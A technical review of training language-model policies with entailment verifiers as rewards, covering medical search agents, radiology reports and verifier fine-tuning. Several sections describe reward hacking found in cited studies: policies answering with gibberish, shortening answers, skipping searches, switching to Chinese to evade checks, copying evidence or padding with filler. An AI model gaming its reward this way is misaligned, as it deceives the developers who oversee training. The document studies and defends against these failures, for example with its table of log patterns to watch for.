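A verifier can pass every test before training and still fail as a reward. The test texts are fixed, but training keeps changing what the policy writes and favors whatever scores highly, including outputs the verifier misjudges. The policy also can't learn unless the scores differ between answers to the same question, and accuracy doesn't measure whether they do.

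### Accurate on a test, wrong in training

Suppose one in a thousand of the policy's outputs is worthless but gets a reward of 1, and every other output gets 0.5. On a test drawn from these outputs, the flaw costs the verifier a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ moves the policy toward

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of a worthless output rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and such outputs end up as 13% of the total. With $\beta=0.05$ they become 96%. A real run usually stops before it gets that far, but it moves in the same direction.

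Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw policies exploit verifiers that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. Fine-tuning a small verifier raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. When they used it as a reward, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training iterations, but GPT-4o, which graded 1,000 answers at each checkpoint, marked fewer of them correct. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best average on mathematics tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the same verifier before fine-tuning.

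The original verifier was also exploitable, since it accepted 23.6% of answers that consisted of an empty symbol, but the policy never learned to give such answers, perhaps because it was too weak. A verifier that outputs only a verdict, without written reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of each main type of fake answer, and the policy trained on it didn't exploit it. Most entailment models also output only a verdict, which may protect them from gibberish but not from fluent text that scores well for the wrong reasons.

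In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the second requirement, variation. Accuracy measures whether a reward ranks outputs correctly, but not how far apart their scores are. They prove that the minimum time needed to improve the policy grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so reducing the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. A policy can therefore improve more slowly under a perfectly accurate reward than under an inaccurate one. The variance also depends on the policy, because the same reward may give one model's outputs very different scores and another's nearly identical ones.

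### A medical search agent with four verifiers

Both problems appeared in one system in May 2026. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,513 medical questions. The policy could search an index of 26 million medical passages, retrieving five per search, and ask a verifier to check its draft. The team changed only the verifier between training runs and tested each policy on 1,479 questions, 87 of them from the same collections as the training questions.

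Two of the four verifiers used no GPT model. One was Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, which chose among the three verdicts by the probability it gave each. The other was PubMedBERT, fine-tuned on MedNLI, where it reached 84.1% accuracy. In the third verifier, GPT-4o-mini split answers into claims and Meditron scored them. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini both split the answers and scored the claims, with a prompt that discouraged neutral verdicts.

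| Verifier used in training | Claims labeled entailed | BERTScore | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | not given | 0.538 | 0.191 |
| Meditron | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| PubMedBERT classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits, Meditron scores | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

BERTScore measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer, and F1 measures shared words. The reward was

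$$R=r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi)+P_{\text{format}},\qquad \phi=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,p_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of claims, $p_k$ is the verifier's confidence in its verdict on claim $k$, and $s_k$ is +1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1.5 for contradiction. $P_{\text{format}}$ is a penalty for missing answer tags or very short answers. The base reward gives 58% of its weight to an exact match with the reference, 25% to F1 and 17% to length, with full marks for length from 80 characters.

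Ji and colleagues multiply the two parts of the reward so that well-supported claims can't make up for a wrong answer, but the weights still allow it. Reference answers run to over 500 characters and outputs to between 200 and 400, so an exact match is practically impossible. With an F1 of 0.2, the base reward is $0.25\times0.2+0.17=0.22$, most of which is for length. An answer that shares no words with the reference still gets a base reward of 0.17. Full support doubles that to about 0.33, which is more than the 0.22 a typical answer with neutral claims gets.

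### When every claim is neutral

Meditron labeled 97% to 99% of claims neutral whatever the evidence. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, each with a base reward of 0.22, and every claim is neutral. Then $\phi=0$ and $R=0.22$ for all eight. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so every advantage is

$$\frac{0.22-0.22}{0+10^{-6}}=0,$$

where the $10^{-6}$ only prevents division by zero. No token becomes more or less likely. If the verifier had found one of the eight fully supported, that answer would have scored 0.44, with an advantage of +2.65 against −0.38 for each of the others.

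In practice the base rewards differ slightly, so training continues on word overlap and length. The few verdicts that aren't neutral can also do harm. If 97% of verdicts are neutral and verdicts are independent, a group of eight answers with three claims each has only a 48% chance of receiving all neutral verdicts. In the remaining groups, one stray verdict may account for most of the difference in reward between answers, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a small difference becomes a full-sized advantage.

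The collapse had several causes. The system had been cutting the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, which left one or two sentences. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of entailed claims from 0% to 35.7%. The share rose to 37.5% when GPT-4o-mini split the claims, and to between 65.6% and 77.5% when it also gave the verdicts. Ji and colleagues blame how Meditron scores claims, since the PubMedBERT classifier didn't collapse. But a verifier given only two sentences of evidence should often return neutral, so the length of the evidence is the first thing to check. They also report two different figures for GPT-4o-mini splitting with Meditron scoring, 37.5% in this experiment and 75.8% in the main results.

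The policy trained with the collapsed verifier, which always returned neutral, still improved to a BERTScore of 0.599, almost the same as with the PubMedBERT classifier. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the checking step, which made the policy put its answers in a readable format. A run that kept this step but gave the verdicts no weight reached only 0.576. Verdicts that are always neutral should have nearly the same effect as verdicts with no weight, so the 0.023 gap roughly indicates how much scores vary between runs and settings. The classifier's 0.009 lead over GPT-4o-mini is well within that variation, and each result comes from a single run. Halving the weight on the classifier's verdicts lowered BERTScore to 0.531 and doubling it lowered BERTScore to 0.545, both about the level of the untrained policy.

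Whether the classifier improved grounding is also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of the claims supported in answers from the policy trained with the collapsed verifier. The figure for the policy trained with the classifier was 54.0%, which the paper attributes to the classifier's own scoring in one place and to GPT-4o-mini's in another. If GPT-4o-mini produced both figures, training with the classifier's useful signal led to less grounded answers than training with the collapsed verifier, which provided no signal.

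### Short answers, no searches, then Chinese

GPT-4o-mini's verdicts varied, and the policy learned to raise its reward without answering better (reward hacking). When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the policy wrote, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The verifier found one claim and labeled it entailed. Ji and colleagues countered each shortcut in turn.

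| What the policy did | Countermeasure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer fell from 394 to 130 characters | Penalty of 0.3 for answers under 50 characters and 0.5 for a missing answer tag | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of answers involved no search |
| Stopped searching | Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of answers involved a search, but length fell to 141 characters |
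| Shortened its answers again | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by the question's difficulty | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Answered in Chinese | "Always respond in English" in the prompt, then retraining | Answers were in English, with an F1 of 0.203 |

Each shortcut raises the reward. One safe claim scores close to the maximum, and adding a second, less certain claim can only lower the average. If the policy retrieves no evidence, nothing can contradict its answer. The verifier's prompt was written for English, so the verifier was less likely to label Chinese answers as contradictions. Losing the word overlap with an English reference lowers the base reward by only about 0.05.

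The paper's training curves suggest that the shortcuts would have appeared even without the countermeasures, although the paper describes each countermeasure as exposing the next shortcut. In a run without countermeasures, the verifier's reward leveled off at about step 50, answers got shorter at about step 60, searches dropped at about step 110, and other languages appeared at about step 140.

Two setups ended without these failures in the main tests. With all four countermeasures, the GPT-4o-mini run reached a BERTScore of 0.601, with every answer in the right format. Training with the PubMedBERT classifier matched that without the added countermeasures, and the training curves showed none of the shortcuts. It is still unclear whether either setup keeps the model searching. With the countermeasures, the GPT-4o-mini policy searched only 0.31 times per question, down from 0.94. On a separate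 set of 85 questions, the policy trained with the classifier didn't search at all.

A flat bonus for searching also rewards useless searches. *MedAgent-R1* instead gives a negative faithfulness score to any answer written without retrieval, and separately rewards searches that return relevant passages. The timing of the verifier's reward may also matter. Ji and colleagues applied it from early in training, whereas Zhichao Xu and colleagues delayed theirs in VERITAS after starting it early had slightly lowered accuracy.

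Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better than a strong one, where "strong" means that the verifier labels more than 75% of claims entailed, whether or not those labels are accurate. Their results with other policies cast doubt on this rule. The same PubMedBERT classifier labeled 85.3% of claims entailed when the policy was Qwen3-4B, yet the policy adopted none of the shortcuts. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, GPT-4o-mini's reward caused a different failure, in which only half of the outputs had a valid answer tag.

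Another medical study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The verifiers rewarded answers for meeting lists of criteria, and three frontier models judged the same answers. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the judges' majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Among criteria that the training verifier had newly begun to accept, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. This suggests that the medical search agent was exploiting a verifier that wasn't accurate enough, and that a more accurate one would have reduced the problem.

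A more accurate verifier would not have removed the problem, because it can't penalize a fault that the reward doesn't cover. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges who didn't see the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less correct, concise and relevant.

### Copying and empty sentences

A policy that writes from retrieved passages can raise its score by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* measured how often a verifier rejects the two kinds of sentence. On four sets of questions, it rejected sentences in the model's own words 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones. If $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and original sentences that the passages support, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, the average reward is

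$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

With made-up values of 0.97 for $s_c$ and 0.87 for $s_a$, copying half the sentences raises the reward from 0.87 to 0.92, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. The table shows the researchers' results from training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. "Empty" sentences are those the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

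| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The KL penalty stopped the copying but more than doubled refusals, and the model trained with a penalty for copying declined most questions. Each penalty prevented one way of exploiting the reward but left others available, much as in the medical study.

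*Copying Is Not Grounding* addresses this by withholding credit instead of adding penalties. A sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and less than half of it is copied. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the others in the group, so a sentence without credit always gets the lowest advantage. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators checked one combination and found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. However, the method counts a close paraphrase as original, and the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer.

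### Leaving out and padding

A policy can also raise its reward by saying less, because the easiest way to avoid unsupported details is to omit details, as with the smallest summarizer that Roit and colleagues trained. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that rewarding only the share of correct claims has this effect, since one true statement scores as well as fifty. In its own experiment, however, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on that reward alone raised the share of correct claims from 45.0% to 69.7% and the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0.

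The formula may explain why, because it favors longer answers. The researchers divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An answer whose claims are all supported therefore scores 0.5 if it makes one claim and 0.95 if it makes twenty.

The trained model's answers became less relevant. GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a small reward for supported claims raised the number of such claims to 38.3 but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with general facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one early version said that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then offered a long and accurate description of immigration law. Replacing the reward for more claims with one for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's raised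 the preference rate to 54.4%. This version produced the gains in accuracy and detail described earlier.

Padding is easiest to measure where a program can compute the true score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Because the program has only 124,416 possible inputs, they could work out which features mattered to each decision. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. When the model was trained on that verifier, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one example from late in training, the model cited eight features when three were enough. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

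Another verifier checked only the decision, not the reasons. Nearly every answer soon got full marks, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. Giving every answer full marks therefore stops learning, just as labeling every answer neutral does.

### Rewards that penalize only contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't penalize a correct claim when the search misses its source. It also gives "I don't know" a 1, because that answer contradicts nothing.

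The comparison method, VeriScore, rewards the share of claims that the evidence supports. The models are versions of Qwen3-8B. Models other than the training verifier checked the claims in long answers, so these results are more independent than most. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
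|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Contradictions only | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so the trained model left out mostly false claims. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

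An all-or-nothing reward also favors shorter answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. In one experiment, a KL weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when any general skill fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the AlpacaEval score stayed stable.

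When the reward was the share of claims without contradictions, rather than all or nothing, the policy produced true but less relevant statements. With either reward, an invented detail isn't penalized if the evidence doesn't mention it, and every answer gets the full reward if the search returns only irrelevant pages. Such a reward suits a policy that should answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information and whose evidence usually covers the question. It is less suitable for legal or medical reasoning when every step needs a source.

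### What to log during training

The training verifier's scores can't reveal its mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with the same verifier and the same training. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The records of prompts, answers and scores follow the same distribution in both, so no program can tell the cases apart from those records without outside information about which answers are correct.

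Simple measurements still help, because a developer knows roughly how a normal answer looks. These are the patterns to watch for:

| Failure | Pattern in the logs |
|---|---|
| Neutral collapse | Nearly all verdicts are neutral, and many groups have identical entailment scores |
| Omission | Length and number of claims fall while the reward rises |
| Search avoidance | Searches per question fall toward zero |
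| Change of language | Fewer answers are in the language of the question |
| Copying | The share of words copied from the evidence rises |
| Vagueness | Refusals, and sentences that the question alone supports, become more common |
| Padding | The number of claims rises while answer accuracy or relevance stays flat or falls |
| Exploited verifier | The reward rises while a second verifier's scores or people's ratings level off or fall |

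Each measurement needs a baseline from the untrained policy. *Copying Is Not Grounding* raises an alarm if copying, empty sentences or refusals rise more than three percentage points above their baselines, or if length falls below 85% of its baseline. A developer should also log each part of the reward separately, since a rising format score can raise the total reward while the entailment score never changes.

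In the medical study, answers got shorter about ten steps after the verifier's reward leveled off, so a check every hundred steps would have come too late. Mahmoud and colleagues ran their check every 25 steps on 300 questions. They measured the share of newly accepted items that a second verifier rejects, which is more sensitive than overall agreement. Suppose a verifier accepted 800 claims before training and now accepts 200 more. If the second verifier rejects 40 of the old claims and 130 of the new ones, it rejects 17% of all accepted claims but 65% of the new ones.

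The second verifier should come from a different model family and training set, and people still have to check answers. High-scoring answers are the most useful to read because wrongly accepted claims would appear there. With 200 answers per checkpoint, people would probably notice a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, which is almost three times its standard error, but they would often miss a rise from 10% to 13%.

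These checks also show which version of the policy to keep. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward peaked at or near the end of the run.

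## Fine-tuning and testing a verifier for a specialised field

Domain fine-tuning means training a verifier further on labeled premise-hypothesis pairs from one field, such as contracts or radiology reports. Most of the work is in creating the pairs. MedNLI's hypotheses are single sentences written by clinicians, so the dataset contains few of the plans, half-finished inferences and habitual mistakes that are common in a policy's reasoning. A verifier trained only on such sentences will have to score text unlike its training data when it is used as a reward.

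### Collecting and labeling real steps

A developer should build the pairs from the policy's own output. The developer runs the policy on questions from the field, using the sampling settings planned for training, and splits the answers into steps with the same program that the reward will use. Each step is then paired with the snippets that the search component returned, cut to the length that the verifier will read. Many of these snippets will be irrelevant, but they should stay in the training data because most pairs the verifier scores will also contain irrelevant snippets.

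Before anyone labels a pair, the developer should set aside whole documents for testing. If steps about the same contract appear in both the training and test data, the verifier can memorize the contract's terms, and the test will overstate how well it handles a new one. With clinical notes, the developer should set aside all the notes about each test patient, since successive notes about a patient repeat one another.

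Experts then label each pair as entailed, neutral or contradicted. They need to label each pair rather than only each step, because a step that one snippet supports is usually neutral toward the others. Two experts can label the pairs independently, and a third can settle disagreements.

A case in *MedAgent-R1* shows why the experts need written rules. A source advised against a drug if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of one-step inferences like this, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A strict reader would label the claim neutral, because the source doesn't rule out a reduced dose at 72. Either label can work, as long as the experts apply it consistently.

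Practice helps with such cases. The annotators for *StepGap* spent half an hour discussing 20 practice steps. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a step had any fault, but only 0.43 for relevant but insufficient evidence. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only nine such steps.

### Contradictions that differ by one detail

If 3% of steps contradict the evidence, experts have to label 1,000 steps to find about 30 contradictions. Edited pairs can supply more. The most useful edits change one detail of the snippet and leave the step alone, as in these made-up examples:

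| Snippet | Step | Edit to the snippet | Verdict after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give 100 mg once daily." | "The daily dose is 100 mg." | "100 mg" becomes "100 mcg" | contradiction |
| "Give 100 mg once daily." | "The daily dose is 100 mg." | "100 mg" becomes "0.1 g" | entailment |
| "Recipient shall not disclose the Information, except to its employees." | "Recipient may disclose the Information to its employees." | the exception disappears | contradiction |
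| "Supplier shall replace defective goods." | "Supplier must replace defective goods." | "shall" becomes "may" | contradiction |

Each step now appears with two verdicts, so the verifier can't infer the right one from the step's wording alone. This removes the clues that let simple classifiers label SNLI and MedNLI pairs without reading the premise. The harmless edit from milligrams to grams also matters because, without such examples, the verifier could learn that any changed number means a contradiction.

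Experts should check the edited pairs because a small change doesn't always produce the intended verdict. If a note reads "The left wrist is fractured", changing "left" to "right" makes the note neutral toward the claim that the left wrist is fractured, because both wrists could be fractured.

The developer should also keep some kinds of edit out of training and use them only for testing. A verifier trained on changed doses and removed exceptions might learn to recognize those two patterns without getting better at finding contradictions in general. Testing it on changed dates and reversed duties would show whether this had happened.

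### Fine-tuning and choosing thresholds

Fine-tuning usually starts from a model already trained on general pairs, and mixing some of those pairs into the new data helps the model keep what it learned. *MedAgent-R1* fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large on MultiNLI, MedNLI and SciTail, a set of science questions. The resulting model reached 89.3% accuracy on medical validation pairs.

They also tested how much the verifier's medical training helped the policy, by training the policy once with a general DeBERTa verifier and once with the medical one. GPT-5.5 then compared the resulting claims with lists that physicians had written. The F1 was 79.5 with the general verifier and 82.6 with the medical one, while answer accuracy was almost the same, at 74.9% and 75.1%. Domain fine-tuning helped modestly in this case, but much less than having a faithfulness reward at all, since the F1 without one was 61.3.

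Thresholds need labeled pairs that played no part in fine-tuning. They also need a correction if contradictions are more common in those pairs than in real use. Suppose a third of the labeled pairs are contradictions, compared with 3% of the pairs the verifier will score. A contradiction probability of 0.9 then corresponds to odds of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.03/0.97}{(1/3)/(2/3)}\approx0.56,$$

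or a probability of about 36%. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to about 86%. The calculation assumes that the verifier's probabilities were accurate on the labeled pairs and that only the proportions differ. It shows why a threshold that looks strict on a balanced dataset can still produce mostly false alarms in training.

*MedAgent-R1* uses an entailment threshold of 0.7, chosen using 200 labeled pairs. At that threshold, 87.5% of the claims the verifier rejected were unsupported, and it rejected 84.2% of all unsupported claims. These figures come from the pairs used to choose the threshold, so they are probably a little optimistic.

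The threshold matters unusually much in that system because a correct answer earns its point for accuracy only if every claim scores above 0.7 against a source it cites. Removing this condition while keeping the rest of the faithfulness reward raised the share of uncited or unsupported claims from 4.7% to 12.8%. But if the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a correct answer with five supported claims loses the point 23% of the time.

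Every 200 training steps, the developers compared the verifier's scores with their initial distribution and rescaled them if they had drifted too far. Rescaling could hide progress, because scores should rise as the policy improves. Only newly labeled reasoning steps can show whether the verifier's probabilities have become less accurate.

### The radiology case

In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an entailment model for radiology and used it as a reward to train a policy that wrote the findings section of a report from chest X-rays. The premises came from a radiologist's report on the same images, so the reward didn't depend on a search component.

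A BERT classifier trained on MedNLI's 13,000 sentence pairs scored 80.9% on MedNLI but only 53.3% on sentences from radiology reports. To adapt it, researchers wrote six rules that automatically labeled sentence pairs from a large collection of reports. For example, if two sentences named the same findings and one negated the other, the rules labeled them a contradiction. The rules produced 6,000 pairs, with 2,000 each for entailment, contradiction and neutral.

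Adding these pairs raised accuracy on radiology sentences to 77.8% and lowered it on MedNLI by only 1.1 points. A medical expert and a language-processing expert labeled the 480 test pairs. The team needed experts only for validation and testing, which kept costs low.

But the rules limited what the classifier could learn. Every contradiction among the new pairs was a negation, and one rule labeled pairs as neutral when they had the same findings but opposite words. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier could catch other contradictions, such as a finding on the wrong side of the body.

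The team tried two versions of the reward, both of which included BERTScore. The first also compared the diseases and body parts named in the generated report with those in the radiologist's, so it gave credit for "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) even if the radiologist had written "There is no left pleural effusion." The second withdrew credit when a sentence contradicted the most similar sentence in the other report.

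The table shows how well a separate program's readings of the generated reports matched its readings of the radiologists' reports for five common conditions.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen, an earlier system | 41.2 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| New system, imitation only | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| With BERTScore as reward | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| With BERTScore and matching terms | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
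| With BERTScore, matching terms and entailment | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

The entailment model contributed none of the 22.1-point rise in F1 over R2Gen that the abstract highlights. It made the policy more cautious. For every 100 conditions present, the policy trained on matching terms reported 73, along with about 85 that were absent. With the entailment model, it reported 65 that were present and about 64 that were absent, so it made about 21 fewer false reports but missed eight more conditions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a hospital would use the reports.

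Two radiologists preferred the new system's reports in 36.5% of cases and R2Gen's in 12.0%, but the new system's reports came from the version trained with BERTScore alone, so no radiologist judged this effect.

One error shows a gap in the reward itself. A radiologist wrote that mild edema "cannot be excluded", and the policy trained with the entailment model wrote, "There is mild pulmonary edema." The correct verdict is neutral. Under Miura and colleagues' formula, a matching term keeps its full credit unless the verdict is contradiction, so the reward would not have penalised this overstatement even with a perfect entailment model.

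### GRACE and its four-billion-parameter verifier

Recent verifiers learn directly from reasoning steps. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collected 160,000 chains of reasoning from ten models answering questions. Some questions required combining facts from Wikipedia passages, and others came from logic exams. Three language models judged whether each step was faithful to the text provided.

The training set has 29,612 steps, mostly ones on which the three models agreed. For the test set, the team chose chains on which the models disagreed, and people labeled the 2,044 steps. The annotators agreed closely (kappa = 0.82). Each unfaithful step is also labeled with one of eight error types. For example, a step that changed "almost all advances" to "every advance" is labeled as an overreaching claim.

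Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's F1 at finding unfaithful steps from 49.6 to 71.2. A fine-tuned four-billion-parameter version reached 68.6, while Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 81.5 without this training. These scores are low partly because the test contains mainly disputed cases.

The team then used a four-billion-parameter verifier as a process reward. The policy's total reward was the F1 score of its answer plus the share of its steps that the verifier labelled faithful. The arrows in the table show the change from rewarding only the answer to rewarding both the answer and the steps.

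| Policy | Answer F1, logic questions | Answer F1, Wikipedia questions | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5 → 56.0 | 39.1 → 40.1 | 63.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.2 → 72.3 | 53.8 → 55.2 | 77.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 → 73.9 | 60.2 → 63.5 | 76.1 → 79.1 |

All six answer scores improved, which is good evidence that the reward didn't harm accuracy. The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence because they come from Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models that labeled the verifier's training data. A Gemma model gave similar results, but another Gemma model had also labeled that data. If these models make the same errors, the verifier could have learned them and the policy could have exploited them without either judge detecting it.

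### StepGap and typed errors

*StepGap* sorts faulty steps into three types, each with its own repair. A verdict of "unfaithful" alone doesn't identify which repair is needed. The policy should retract the claim if the evidence contradicts it, search again if the evidence is about something else, and search for the missing link if the evidence is relevant but insufficient.

The verifier uses a language model to check whether the step addresses the right person or thing and to pick out a short quotation from the evidence. An entailment model then compares the quotation with the claim. If there is no suitable quotation for a final answer, the verifier tries evidence from earlier searches.

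On 181 steps labeled by people, this combination had an F1 of 72.0 for finding faulty steps. A version that used only a language model scored 70.1, and the entailment model alone scored 61.7. But about 59% of the steps were faulty, so a program that flagged every step would have scored about 74. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure, but its published values don't fit the published precision and recall, which imply about 65% for the combination and 63% for the language model alone. There is little evidence that the combination detects faults better than the language model alone.

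The reward adds 0.20 for a sound step, subtracts 0.05 for one with insufficient evidence, and subtracts 0.10 for one with irrelevant evidence. Even a step with a detected contradiction gains 0.05, because the developers found that penalizing contradictions led the policy to write vaguer claims that were harder to check. A retraction in the next step adds another 0.15, and ignoring the contradiction subtracts 0.15.

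With these values, two sound steps earn 0.40. A contradicted claim followed by a sound retraction also earns $0.05+0.20+0.15=0.40$, so the reward does not favor being right the first time. The program recognizes retractions partly by phrases such as "actually" and "I was wrong", which a policy could learn to insert. The developers did not see this behavior in runs of 200 iterations.

The table gives the percentage of exactly matching answers, averaged over three training runs.

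| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Answer, and whether each step is faulty | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Answer and type of fault | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| Answer, type of fault and repair | 35.4 | 25.4 |

The full reward improved Qwen by 3.3 points but made Llama 2.7 points worse. The developers had tuned the reward's values on Qwen. Changing the policy will therefore probably require tuning the reward again, even if the verifier and the field stay the same.

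### Clinicians' criteria in FaithMed

Experts can also contribute criteria instead of labeled pairs. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on yes-or-no questions about medical reasoning, such as whether the policy had assessed the relevance of its evidence. They began with 26 criteria and had a language model apply them to 300 sample answers. They merged criteria whose results were strongly correlated and dropped those that almost all or almost none of the answers met, since these can't distinguish one answer from another. Fifteen remained, and a medical expert edited the final list.

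During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored each step against the relevant criteria, and the program compared that score only with those of steps written in similar situations. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 47.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 56.5% to 61.2% for Qwen3-4B. Nearly all of the gain depended on attaching the scores to individual steps, because accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8% when the team gave each answer one score for its whole reasoning process.

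### How far the gains carry over

The radiology case is the clearest evidence that training in one field may not carry over to another. Accuracy fell from 80.9% on MedNLI to 53.3% on chest X-ray reports, even though both are medical. Developers should likewise test a verifier trained on contracts before relying on it for statutes.

Policies transfer somewhat better than verifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on four medical datasets and also tested them on three new ones. The larger model gained 5.8 points on the training datasets and 3.1 on the new ones, although its score on one of the new datasets fell by 2.6. The smaller model gained 7.6 and 5.7 points, respectively. All seven datasets are medical, so the results don't show whether the gains would transfer to law.

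The same limit applies to the other two systems. Pham and colleagues trained their policies on the same four datasets they had built GRACE from. The Qwen policy trained with *StepGap* improved on datasets outside its training data, but those also consist of questions about Wikipedia.

### A language model as judge

A developer with too few experts to write training pairs for fine-tuning can use a large language model as the verifier, which needs none. On GRACE's disputed steps, the best large model scored about ten points higher than the best small fine-tuned model. Results also depend on the prompt. Removing the list of error types from it lowered Gemma-4-31B's F1 from 77.5 to 68.8.

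Running a verifier during training can be affordable. In one *StepGap* training run, GPT-4.1-mini made about 72,000 checks for about $22, or 31 cents per thousand. A frontier model would cost far more, but a developer can use an expensive judge to label training examples for a smaller one, as *VERITAS* did. In *StepGap*, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way kept 87% of the original verifier's F1.

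A judge may also give most steps the same verdict. When *StepGap* used GPT-5-mini for every part of the check, the model labelled 87.8% of steps as having irrelevant evidence and found no contradictions.

### Theorem provers and rules of logic

A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises by formal rules. *LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2026) uses a prover called Isabelle to score reasoning steps. A language model first translates each step into formal logic, adding assumptions that a reader would take for granted. The step scores 1 if the prover confirms it and 0 if the prover rejects it. If the translation isn't valid formal logic, the score is the average probability that the policy gave to the step's words.

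Translation was the bottleneck. Only 13.5% of translations were valid without the added assumptions and 39.5% with them, so even with the assumptions about 60% of steps were scored on the model's confidence instead of a proof. Letting the language model revise failed translations after reading the prover's error messages raised the valid share to 72.6%.

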